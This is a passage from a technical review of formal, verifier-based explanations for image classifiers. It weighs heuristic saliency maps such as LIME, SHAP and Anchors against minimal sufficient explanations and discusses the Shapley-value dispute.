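In example two, the program first proposes the empty set, which can't change the class. The removal loop might then return {$v_1$, $v_2$, $v_3$}. The next proposal could be {$v_1$}, which can't change the class either, and the loop finds {$u$} among the remaining features. The program then proposes {$u$, $v_1$}, {$u$, $v_2$} and {$u$, $v_3$}, all of which can change the class. No proposals remain, so the list of two minimal explanations is complete.

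Yu and colleagues could finish the list for images only after shrinking them to 10 by 10 pixels. Their classifiers were boosted trees (sums of small decision trees) instead of neural networks, with 25 trees of depth 3 per class. A tree of that depth tests at most seven features, so the trees for one class can use at most 175 pixels, and any pixel that no tree tests is irrelevant. A fully connected neural network usually gives every pixel some weight, so the list would be far longer and each check slower.

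A user can stop the program early and calculate values from the explanations found so far. On the small pictures of "1" and "3", these values differed from the exact ones by an average of 0.057 per pixel after 10 seconds and 0.027 after 20 minutes. There was no exact result for the full 784 pixels, so Yu and colleagues used the values after two hours for comparison. The one-hour values were close to these, but that is weaker evidence than it seems if the two-hour list includes everything from the first hour. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that fast convergence is not guaranteed in general.

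Random orders are more practical for neural networks. With 20 orders, the share of explanations that include a pixel has a standard error of about 0.11 when that share is near one half. This is precise enough to distinguish pixels that almost always stay fixed from pixels that rarely do. Computing the 20 explanations would take at least ten minutes per digit at the speed of VeriX+ on the fully connected MNIST network. The shares estimate a different quantity from formal feature attribution, because some explanations come from many more orders than others. They would also have been more informative than the intersection of the ten explanations of the "0", since an empty intersection doesn't show which pixels appeared in nine of them.

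### Pixels in the black background

Wu and colleagues argue that the scattered background pixels in VeriX explanations of digits carry information, because a digit is partly defined by where there is no ink. For a handwritten "1", they coloured each fixed pixel by the class of its counterexample. Different groups of pixels ruled out an "8", a "5" and a "2". They found similar scatter in the explanations of several more complicated MNIST networks, and concluded that such networks must check for the absence of white pixels as well as their presence.

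The aircraft pictures support the same conclusion. The network estimates how far the plane is from the centreline of the taxiway, and the explanations mostly follow the painted lines. In some pictures they also include the bottom middle of the image, where there is no line. The absence of a line there does give the network some information about the plane's position.

An explanation limited to the stroke would leave out background pixels that a sufficient explanation may need. If whitening some of those pixels changed the classifier's prediction from "2" to "0", an explanation that let them take any value could not guarantee a prediction of "2".

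The MNIST explanations in VeriX's main comparison let each pixel change by at most 5%, so a black pixel can brighten only to 0.05, a shade that is hard to tell from black. The counterexamples behind these explanations therefore add faint grey noise to the digit, not white strokes, and a person would still read them correctly. Wu and colleagues illustrated their argument with images whose background pixels they had painted white, but they describe those images as "simply illustrative". Under this limit, the proof shows that faint noise can mislead the network if the noise includes the pixels in the explanation.

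In a linear classifier, the pixels that matter for faint noise are the same ones that matter for strokes, because whitening a pixel has exactly 20 times the effect of brightening it by 5%. But in a network with several layers, whitening a pixel and brightening it by 5% can have completely different effects.

An explanation may also include seemingly irrelevant pixels because of the network itself. Some pixels near the edge are black in every training picture. In a fully connected network, each training step changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the brightness of its pixel, so ordinary training leaves these pixels' weights at their random starting values. If the network reacts when such a pixel brightens, the reaction comes from those starting values and has nothing to do with digits. The explanation is then right to include the pixel, but it shows a defect of the network. In a convolutional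 network, the same first-layer weights are applied across the whole picture, so training does adjust them. Wu and colleagues found MNIST explanations less scattered for convolutional networks, and on traffic signs their convolutional network could ignore most of the area outside the sign.

Yu and colleagues raise a related objection: formal explanations in general are longer than they need to be, because a verifier has to consider every combination of values, including ones that never occur in practice. Independent noise in hundreds of background pixels is one such combination.

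The number of background pixels in an explanation also needs to be compared with the number expected by chance. If 600 of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit are black, a random selection of 180 pixels would contain about 138 black ones. An explanation with 138 black pixels among its 180 therefore doesn't contain disproportionately many background pixels.

Several checks can distinguish information about the absence of ink from an artefact. Background pixels that carry such information should lie where rival digits have strokes, and they should reappear in explanations of a network retrained from different starting values. A direct test is to whiten a group of background pixels from the explanation, then separately whiten an equally large group of freed background pixels, and run the network on each image. If only the first change alters the class, the explanation includes places where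 ink would matter.

### Explanations inside the annotated sign

Another way to judge relevance is to compare the explanation with the part of the picture that people identify as the object. Images in the GTSRB traffic sign dataset come with a box marking the sign. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* reports that 93.33% of the features in its formal explanations were inside this box, compared with 60.36% for Anchors.

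The paper gives no figure for pixels chosen at random, but the image format allows an estimate. According to the dataset's official page, *gtsrb dataset*, each image shows one sign with a border of 10%, and at least 5 pixels. If the border is a tenth of the sign's width on each side, the box covers about 69% of a large image. With a 5-pixel border, the box covers 44% of an image 30 pixels wide. Random pixels would be inside the box roughly half to two thirds of the time. Anchors does about as well as chance by this measure, while 93.33% is clearly better.

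The feature order may explain part of that result. The loop freed the pixels with the lowest sensitivity scores first, so the explanation tends to keep the pixels with the highest scores. If those pixels are mostly on the sign, the explanation will be too, whether or not the proofs add anything. Running the loop with random orders and measuring the share inside the box would show how much the order contributes.

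A high share doesn't show that the explanation describes the network correctly, either. Suppose all the "stop" signs in the training data stood in front of the same grey wall, and the network learned to recognise the wall. A correct explanation would mark the wall and score close to zero, while a program that marked the centre of every picture without running the network would score close to 100%. The test measures whether the marked pixels are on the sign, which is good evidence about the explanation only if we know that the network uses the sign.

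People can also be wrong about which features matter to a network that works well. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* shows a sign whose red ring the program could free at the coarsest stage, although most people would call the ring important. This result means only that changes to the ring within the experiment's 1% radius don't alter the classification while the explanation stays fixed. The network might still fail to recognise the sign without a ring.

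A better test would use a network whose behaviour is known in advance. For example, a researcher could add a small coloured patch to each training picture and make the class depend only on the patch. A useful explanation should then contain pixels from the patch, and any pixels from elsewhere would result from errors in the method or quirks of the network. Wu and colleagues suggest evaluation in a controlled setting as future work.

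They also leave human evaluation to future work. They use the number of pixels as a proxy for quality and acknowledge that there is no consensus on whether this is the right measure. A small set is easier to look at, but it may not help someone understand the network. A study could show people explanations and ask them to predict how the network will classify altered versions of the picture. Some alterations should change freed pixels by more than the radius, where the guarantee no longer applies but participants may assume it does.

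### Size as a warning sign

The size of an explanation may be informative about the prediction even if the choice of pixels is partly arbitrary. Wu and colleagues compared explanations of correct and wrong predictions on MNIST for the ordinary network and the one trained to be robust. They used original digits and ones manipulated to mislead the network. Each average covers 300 images at a radius of 5%, again excluding empty explanations.

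| Network and digits | Pixels, correct predictions | Pixels, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original | 177.20 | 398.85 |
| Ordinary, manipulated | 466.30 | 562.07 |
| Robust, original | 128.22 | 311.14 |
| Robust, manipulated | 298.57 | 536.41 |

For original digits, explanations of wrong predictions are more than twice as large as those of correct predictions. Leaving out empty explanations understates this difference, because in the robust network about half of the correct predictions have an empty explanation, but only 2% of the wrong ones do. Counting empty explanations as zero pixels would change that network's averages to about 61 pixels for correct predictions and 305 for wrong ones.

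Networks often misclassify images when two classes have similar scores, and this narrow margin is probably why the explanations for those images tend to be large. In the example with 784 equally influential pixels, reducing the margin from 2.5 to 0.5 would increase the explanation from 535 to 735 pixels. Computing the margin takes only a single run of the network, so explanation size is worth computing as a warning only if it helps detect mistakes better than the margin alone.

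Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison on out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike those the network learned from. They gave the convolutional MNIST network 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 traffic signs, after cropping the colour images to the size of a digit and converting them to greyscale. They then tried to separate the digits from the other images by explanation size. The area under the ROC curve was 93% for the photographs and 98% for the signs. This is the probability that a randomly chosen photograph or sign has a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit, so guessing would score 50%. The network's highest class probability, a standard signal for detecting such images, did worse on both.

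The task was easy, though, because digit images are mostly black and photographs are not, so average brightness alone might separate them well. Brightness also affects the size of an explanation, because black pixels can only get brighter, while grey pixels can get brighter or darker. In a linear classifier where half the weights are positive, changing a black pixel cannot reduce the margin in about half of cases, whereas changing almost any grey pixel can. A grey picture would therefore tend to have a larger explanation than a black one with the same margin, even if both resembled the training data equally. White letters on a black background would be a harder and more informative test.

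Wu and colleagues say they wanted to illustrate a use for formal explanations, not to compete with the best detection methods. Each explanation takes about 40 seconds on that network, which is too slow for most live systems. Anyone who uses explanation size as a warning also has to keep the radius, feature order, verifier and time limit constant.

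## Testing whether saliency maps miss features

The complaint that saliency maps miss features can mean three things. The pixels with the highest scores may not be sufficient for the decision, a relevant pixel may have a score near zero (a missed feature), or an irrelevant pixel may have a high score (a false alarm). A map can have one of these faults without the others, so each needs its own test.

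### How to test a map with a verifier

Sufficiency is the easiest property to test. The test fixes the $k$ pixels with the highest scores, lets the others vary within the radius, and calls the verifier. One call tests only one value of $k$, and the choice of $k$ is arbitrary, so a better test finds the smallest $k$ for which the proof succeeds. Fixing more pixels never invalidates a guarantee, so binary search finds this number in about ten calls for an MNIST digit. Some of the $k$ pixels may still be redundant, and the removal loop can free those, starting with the lowest scores.

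With a complete verifier, this procedure returns the same explanation as the removal loop does when it uses the map as its feature order. The smallest sufficient $k$ corresponds to the loop's first failure, and the loop frees the redundant pixels after that. Running the loop with a map therefore also gives the result of this test.

In the made-up "2" with four superpixels, the proof first succeeds with the top 415 pixels ranked by LIME's signed scores. The loop then frees four of these, leaving the 411 pixels given earlier. A random ranking needs only about 280. This comparison is essential because $k$ also depends on the network and the radius, so a large $k$ alone doesn't show that the ranking is bad.

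Running the removal loop in reverse, from the highest score to the lowest, can reveal missed features because it reaches the low-scoring pixels last. With a complete verifier, the result is a minimal explanation, so every pixel in it is relevant, and any with a low score is proven to be a feature the saliency map missed. In example two, changing $u$ alone had no effect, so single-pixel occlusion gives it a score of zero. The reversed loop frees the other three features and returns {$u$}.

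However, a pixel is relevant if it belongs to any minimal explanation, and nearly every pixel may qualify. Even a good map will therefore probably fail this test somewhere. Giving a necessary pixel a score near zero is a much more serious error, and checking for it takes one verifier call per low-scoring pixel. A graded alternative is to run the loop in about 20 random orders and check whether the pixels that often stay fixed also have high scores.

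False alarms are the hardest to prove, because proving that a pixel is irrelevant means ruling out exponentially many sets of pixels. The proof is easy when all of a pixel's first-layer weights are zero, because the network ignores that pixel. LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score, so it scores such a pixel highly whenever its neighbours matter.

Calling a highlighted pixel a false alarm only makes sense at a radius where the class can change. If the formal explanation is empty, no pixel is relevant, so every score above zero counts as a false alarm. The explanation was empty for about half of the correctly classified digits in the robust MNIST network that Wu and colleagues tested. It would be absurd to conclude that every possible map of those digits is wrong.

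### Sufficiency tests on images

Wu and colleagues tested 100 Anchors explanations per dataset on substituted backgrounds. They also counted how many survived 100 and 500 substitutions. The last column gives the number we would expect to survive if every explanation failed on exactly one background in 20.

| Substituted backgrounds | MNIST survivors | GTSRB survivors | Expected at 95% precision |
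|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 72 | 60 |
| 100 | 52 | 23 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 15 | 0 |

The last column matters because Anchors looks for explanations that hold almost always, with a default target of 95%. The explanations exceeded that target on both datasets, at least if the substituted backgrounds are comparable to the alterations Anchors samples, so the failures don't show that Anchors falls short of its target. The 37 explanations of digits that passed all 1,000 trials are probably quite robust, since a failure rate above 0.3% would most likely have caused at least one failure.

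*Explaining, Fast and Slow* ran the test with a verifier instead of substituted pictures. It checked Anchors and SIS (sufficient input subsets), another heuristic that looks for a nearly sufficient set, on 100 images per dataset.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors, sufficient sets | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS, sufficient sets | 22% | 0% | 6% |
| Anchors, seconds | 0.56 | 1.17 | 0.14 |
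| SIS, seconds | 322.72 | 553.92 | 95.13 |
| Formal method with abstraction, seconds | 121.95 | 1,180.5 | 10,235 |

This test gives the most direct evidence that heuristic explanations of images are insufficient, because it uses the formal definition and covers three datasets. The paper describes the heuristics as faster, but on MNIST SIS took more than twice as long as the formal method and still failed on 78% of the digits.

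These failures mean something different from those in the VeriX experiment. A counterexample here only adds faint noise outside the explanation instead of replacing the background, so the failures reflect how fragile the network is as well as what the explanation leaves out.

The percentages also don't show whether a set fails because it contains the wrong pixels or too few. In the example with 784 equally influential pixels, a set is sufficient exactly when it contains at least 535 pixels, regardless of which ones. A comparison with random sets of the same size would separate the two causes. If the verifier is incomplete and the test counts every unproved set as insufficient, the true shares of sufficient sets are higher than the table shows.

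### Why small size proves little

Wu and colleagues also compared explanation sizes. VeriX explanations averaged 180.6 pixels on MNIST, against 432.8 for LIME and 494.9 for Anchors. On GTSRB the averages were 357.0, 452.9 and 557.7.

The comparison with LIME is weak because LIME scores every superpixel and the user decides how many to show, so it does not return a set. Suppose a digit has 14 superpixels of 56 pixels each. If the user shows the top three, LIME marks 168 pixels, which is fewer than VeriX marks. If the user shows the top eight, it marks 448. LIME's average of 432.8 pixels therefore depends as much on the number of superpixels shown as on the scores. A fair comparison would rank the pixels by LIME score and report the smallest $k$ for which the top $k$ pixels are sufficient.

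The Anchors result is more informative because Anchors chooses its own set of features. Its explanations were more than twice as large as the formal ones on MNIST, yet most failed when the background changed.

*EXP-CAM* (2025) trains a mask that keeps as few pixels as possible while preserving the class and the network's confidence. On a three-layer convolutional MNIST network, the mask keeps about 8 to 16 of the 784 pixels (1% to 2%), whereas formal explanations cover large parts of the digit. The paper concludes that its explanations are more faithful and capture the decisive strokes. Their small size does not establish this, because pixels that preserve the class in a masked image may not preserve it under every allowed change to the other pixels. One verifier call per image would show whether the 8 to 16 pixels are sufficient in the formal sense.

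### Counting exceptions in tables of data

A yes-or-no test gives the same result for an explanation with one rare exception as for one that fails half the time. *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019) instead measured how often Anchors explanations hold. The study used three tables of data about people, covering income, loans and reoffending. It left out images, because the method needs a logical description of all valid inputs, which is hard to write for images.

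They trained binarized neural networks, whose weights and neuron outputs are all either −1 or 1. Such a network translates exactly into a logical formula. They added the conditions in the Anchors explanation and a description of the valid inputs, then had a program count the solutions:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{inputs that match the explanation and get the predicted class}}{\text{inputs that match the explanation}}$$

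Anchors estimated its own precision at about 0.99 for 300 inputs per dataset. The table shows the average difference between that estimate and the counted precision, first for all inputs and then for only those that differ from the original in at most half of the features outside the explanation.

| Dataset | All inputs | Nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Reoffending | 0.25 | 0.21 |
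| Loans | 0.13 | 0.08 |

An average difference of 0.34 is large. It suggests that a typical income explanation holds for about two thirds of the matching inputs, not 99%.

Part of the difference may come from the choice of inputs. Anchors estimates precision on samples modelled on the data, while the count over all inputs weights every combination of values equally. An explanation can hold for almost all real people and still fail for many combinations that no real person has. Restricting the count to nearby inputs reduced the difference on all three datasets, which fits this account, but the difference remained substantial for income and reoffending.

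The counts are also approximate, since the program guarantees each one only to within a factor of 1.8. Precision is the ratio of two counts, so that guarantee alone is too loose to establish a difference of 0.13. Narodytska and colleagues rely on earlier tests, in which the actual error was about 4%.

The networks were small, with three internal blocks and about 25 neurons per layer. The study shows that Anchors can be badly overconfident on tabular data, but it gives no figure for images.

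### Formal attribution against LIME and SHAP

Yu and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP with formal feature attribution, which scores a feature by the share of all minimal explanations that contain it. This comparison can reveal both features that LIME and SHAP miss and features they wrongly mark as important.

In one example, a boosted-tree model predicts an income below $50,000 for a salesman with a bachelor's degree. The prediction has two minimal explanations, one combining education with working hours and the other combining education with marital status. Education is in both, so it is necessary and has an attribution of 1. Neither LIME nor SHAP ranks education first, and both give a non-zero score to "relationship", which is in neither explanation.

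The example also shows how sensitive formal relevance can be to small changes in the model. The trees' outputs add up to −0.4073 for this person, and any total below zero means a low income. With education and working hours fixed, the other features can raise the total to at most −0.0010, so the prediction stays the same. A slightly different tree would make this explanation insufficient and could change which features count as relevant, although each feature's influence would be almost the same.

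Across 11 tables of data, Yu and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. LIME's averages ranged from −0.36 to 0.22 and SHAP's from −0.39 to 0.27.

The image tests used 15 pictures for each of three tasks, which were distinguishing the digits in two MNIST pairs and detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The reference was the exact attribution for images of 10 by 10 pixels and the attribution computed in two hours for images of 28 by 28. The table also gives rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and mostly measures how well the tops of two rankings agree.

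| Images | LIME, tau | SHAP, tau | LIME, overlap | SHAP, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10, "1" or "3" | −0.15 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10 × 10, "1" or "7" | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| 10 × 10, X-rays | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 28 × 28, "1" or "3" | −0.80 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 28 × 28, "1" or "7" | −0.79 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| 28 × 28, X-rays | −0.66 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

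SHAP agrees moderately with the formal ranking, but LIME does not agree with it at all. Yu and colleagues call both quite erroneous, which obscures the large difference between them.

LIME's values near −0.80 are suspicious. A random map would score about 0, so noise can't explain an almost reversed ranking, but ties might. With two classes, the trees can use at most 350 of the 784 pixels, so at least 434 pixels are tied at an attribution of zero. The result can depend heavily on how the comparison ranks them. The overlap of 0.03 is better evidence against LIME because it concerns the top of the ranking, which ties at zero don't affect.

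Even a perfect description of a model's weights might score badly in this comparison. Yu and colleagues also tested logistic regression models that predict from tabular data which software changes will introduce defects. Kendall's tau was between −0.13 and 0.05 for both LIME and SHAP. Logistic regression is a linear classifier, the easiest kind for these methods to describe, so it is unlikely that both described it completely wrongly. More probably, counting minimal explanations measures something other than influence, as in the earlier example with five additive costs.

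Yu and colleagues say that their conclusion depends on formal attribution being the correct measure. Without that assumption, their results show that the methods disagree, but not which one is wrong.

### SHAP and the pixels that can change the class

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) compared SHAP with contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that can be changed to alter the predicted class. They trained 100 trees of depth 6 to tell real MNIST digits from fakes made by an image generator, with 16 possible shades of grey per pixel. The trees classified about 80% of test images correctly.

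For each of 100 random images, the researchers collected the pixels in the 100 smallest contrastive explanations, about 60 pixels on average. They then took the same number of pixels with the largest absolute SHAP scores. The two sets shared 40% of their pixels. Random sets of 60 pixels would share about 8%.

SHAP finds these pixels about five times as often as chance. For one real "6", most of the edge pixels that SHAP marked as important were necessary features, meaning they could change the class on their own. The fakes often had a few grey pixels at the edge, and the trees had learned to detect them. SHAP's map marked the right place here, but only the contrastive explanations showed why those pixels mattered.

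The other 60% are weaker evidence of missed features than they seem. Every pixel in a contrastive explanation also belongs to some minimal explanation, so all of the roughly 60 pixels are relevant, and SHAP ranked about 36 of them below its top 60. But the overlap doesn't show how far below they ranked, and a pixel in 61st place out of 784 does not have a score near zero.

There is more direct evidence that LIME misses relevant features. It gave low ranks to some features that appear in the contrastive explanations Izza and Marques-Silva computed for digits and traffic signs, and features in those explanations are relevant.

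### The dispute over Shapley values

A SHAP map could be poor because it was computed from too few samples. But Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that even exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a small decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

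A toy classifier with four pixels, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $j$, shows how this can happen. Each pixel is black or white, and all four are white in the picture. If $j$ is black, the class is always "2". If $j$ is white, the class is "2" only when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are white too.

As long as $a$, $b$ and $c$ stay white, the class is "2" whatever the value of $j$. Blackening $a$, $b$ or $c$ changes the class. The only minimal explanation is therefore {$a$, $b$, $c$}, so all three are necessary and $j$ is irrelevant.

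Now score the output as 1 for "2" and 0 otherwise. In the version of Shapley values that the critics use, a coalition's value is the average output when its features keep their values and the others take every combination equally often:

$$v(S) = \text{average of } f(x') \text{ over all } x' \text{ with } x'_i = x_i \text{ for } i \in S$$

Fixing $j$ at white lowers this average by 0.4375 if $j$ is the first pixel to join the coalition, by 0.375 if it is second, by 0.25 if it is third and by nothing if it is last. Each position is equally likely, so the Shapley value of $j$ is the average of these four changes, about −0.266. The four pixels' Shapley values sum to 0.4375, the output for the picture minus the overall average, which leaves 0.234 each for $a$, $b$ and $c$, so the irrelevant pixel has the largest absolute value. LIME has the same problem, since with black replacement and equal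 weights it gives $j$ a coefficient of −0.875 and each of the others 0.125.

Shapley values always give zero to a feature that never affects the output, but pixel $j$ does affect it. Its current value is already the worst one for the predicted class, so changing it can only make "2" more secure. Station 3 in the radio example had a cost of zero for the same reason.

In the toy classifier, the minus sign is helpful. The score of −0.266 correctly shows that a white $j$ makes "2" less likely on average, so a reader who sees the sign will not mistake $j$ for a reason for the decision. But the sign would be lost in a heatmap of absolute values, the form that Yu and colleagues and Ignatiev and colleagues used in their comparisons. *Explainability is NOT a Game* also rejects the sign as a defence of such scores, finding that it does not reveal whether a feature is relevant. In the paper's tree,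 the irrelevant feature plays no part in producing the prediction or in changing it.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) also argues that counting only the smallest explanations, instead of all minimal ones, would not fix the problems with Shapley values, and that its criticism does not depend on an unusual definition of them. It claims that Shapley values do not correlate with the information in adversarial examples (small changes that alter the class). The real-versus-fake study, which Marques-Silva also co-wrote, is hard to reconcile with this claim as a general rule. In that study, SHAP's top pixels matched contrastive explanations, the sets of pixels that such changes need, far better than chance.

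The criticism first applied to classifiers whose classes are treated as numbers, as in the toy example. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends it to models that predict a quantity, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends it to models with continuous outputs. Converting the output to a smooth score does not automatically remove the problem.

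It is less clear how common the problem is in practice. Huang and Marques-Silva count the cases in several datasets in which at least one irrelevant feature has a higher Shapley value than at least one relevant feature. This standard is strict, because a map fails if a single barely relevant feature falls below a single irrelevant one, even if it ranks all the important features correctly. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves it to future research to determine how often functions behave this way.

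### A corrected Shapley value

The critics later narrowed their claim. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the fault entirely to $v(S)$, the value that existing methods give a coalition, not to Shapley's rule for dividing it. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, likewise argue that explainable AI can keep Shapley values if it defines the scores differently, and propose a practical way to estimate the new scores. The slides for a July 2026 conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, call the corrected version nuSHAP.

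One way to remove the fault is to give a coalition the value 1 if fixing its features is sufficient for the class, and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature $j$ then always scores 0. Any sufficient coalition contains a minimal explanation, which doesn't include $j$, so the coalition is still sufficient without $j$. In the toy classifier, $a$, $b$ and $c$ get 1/3 each and $j$ gets 0. This score is called the Shapley–Shubik power index in game theory.

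The removal loop gives a simple way to estimate the index. In a random feature order, the first feature to fail its test is the one whose return makes the fixed features sufficient again, so a feature's index is the share of random orders in which it fails first. Binary search finds the first failure in about ten verifier calls for an MNIST digit, which is far less work than computing a complete explanation. But each order contributes only one pixel, so a detailed map of all 784 pixels would take thousands of orders.

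This correction fixes false alarms by making the score measure how often a feature determines whether a set is sufficient, rather than how strongly the network responds to that feature.

### The case for heuristic maps

Gradients, LIME and SHAP estimate influence, which can be useful to know in itself. Like most heuristic methods, they were not meant to find a sufficient set. Formal attribution can't replace these estimates, since it gave $a$ and $d$ the same value in example one.

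Heuristics also alter the image differently from the verifier. A high LIME score could look like a false alarm in a formal test at a small radius, even though LIME correctly measured the effect of removing the whole superpixel. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) notes a related criticism of practical sufficiency tests, that the altered inputs may look nothing like real data and the result depends on how the test fills in the missing features. Any claim that a map misses a feature should therefore include the range of changes considered.

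A single formal explanation also misses relevant features, usually many. Wu and colleagues' explanations from random orders covered about 37% of the pixels. If ten such explanations of one digit overlapped only as much as random sets do, together they would cover about 99% of the pixels, all of them relevant, and each would omit more than 60% of these. A formal explanation read as a list of everything relevant does worse than many heatmaps on the test for missed features. Its advantage is that, unlike any heatmap, it is guaranteed to be sufficient.

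*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* makes a more general defence. It accepts many of the criticisms, including that nobody knows what a perfect attribution method would look like, but treats them mainly as guidance for research. It objects to "explainability perfectionism", the refusal to use any method until its target is perfectly defined. This argument is reasonable for someone exploring a model or looking for errors in it, where a wrong lead only wastes some time, but it is poor when a person has to rely on the explanation of a single decision, because they cannot tell from the map whether it is wrong.

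### Tests for networks too large to verify

For large networks, researchers need a test that works without proofs. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) arrange four photographs in a square, two from a target class such as "tabby" cat and two from other classes. They check where a saliency map's scores for the target class fall. Positive scores count as true positives on the target photographs and as false positives elsewhere. Negative scores count as false negatives on the target photographs and as true negatives elsewhere.

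Suppose the positive scores add up to 60 on the cats and 20 on the other photographs, and the negative scores add up to 10 on the cats and 30 on the other photographs. The precision is 60/80, or 75%, and the sensitivity is 60/70, or 86%.

Precision can reveal something like false alarms if the network finds its evidence for "tabby" only in the cat photographs. If it has learned to associate cats with sofas, a sofa in another photograph is also legitimate evidence, and the test would wrongly count highlighting it as an error.

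The test cannot detect missed features, because a score of zero adds nothing to any of the four totals. Sensitivity usually does measure how much is missed. Here, if a map ignored half of the cats' relevant pixels, and the positive and negative scores there both fell by half, sensitivity would still be 86% (30/35).

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) divides an image into sufficient pixels, further pixels that make the set complete (both sufficient and necessary), and pixels that only adjust the network's confidence. The method needs no access to the network's weights. The paper claims that logic-based explanations are unsuitable for image classifiers because they are practical only for linear or monotonic models. VeriX and its successors disprove this for small networks, but logic-based explanations are still impractical for large ones.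 The paper's division of pixels could serve as a reference for testing saliency maps on large networks, though only relative to the masking colour it uses.

### Which charges hold for images

| Charge | Evidence from images | Models | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen features are not sufficient | At most 25% of Anchors and SIS sets passed a verifier's test | Small networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB | Established for Anchors and SIS |
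| A relevant feature scores near zero | LIME ranked some features of contrastive explanations low; SHAP's top pixels left out 60% of the pixels in the smallest ones | Digit and traffic-sign classifiers; boosted trees for SHAP | Likely for LIME, weak for SHAP |
| An irrelevant feature scores high | LIME's rankings disagreed with formal attribution, and SHAP's agreed moderately | Boosted trees, images up to 28 × 28 | Indirect |

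Evidence from neural networks that classify images solidly supports only the charge that explanations are insufficient, and only for two methods that try to return sufficient sets. For LIME, SHAP and gradient maps, this charge means little until someone specifies how many top pixels to keep, because a small enough selection will always be insufficient whenever the formal explanation isn't empty.

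The proof that Shapley values can produce false alarms is sound, but it concerns constructed functions in which features can take any value. It shows that false alarms are possible for image classifiers as well, but not that they are frequent. The complete lists of minimal explanations for the 10 by 10 images would be enough to count false alarms pixel by pixel, but Yu and colleagues report only average errors and rank agreement for those images.

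The verifier-based tests all used networks far smaller than those that classify ImageNet photographs. For example, one experiment in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* used an MNIST network with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons. The much larger CNN-7 would be a good network to test next. The test would be feasible there even at several minutes per verifier call, because finding the smallest sufficient $k$ takes about ten calls instead of hundreds. However, "unknown" answers would often leave only an upper limit on $k$.
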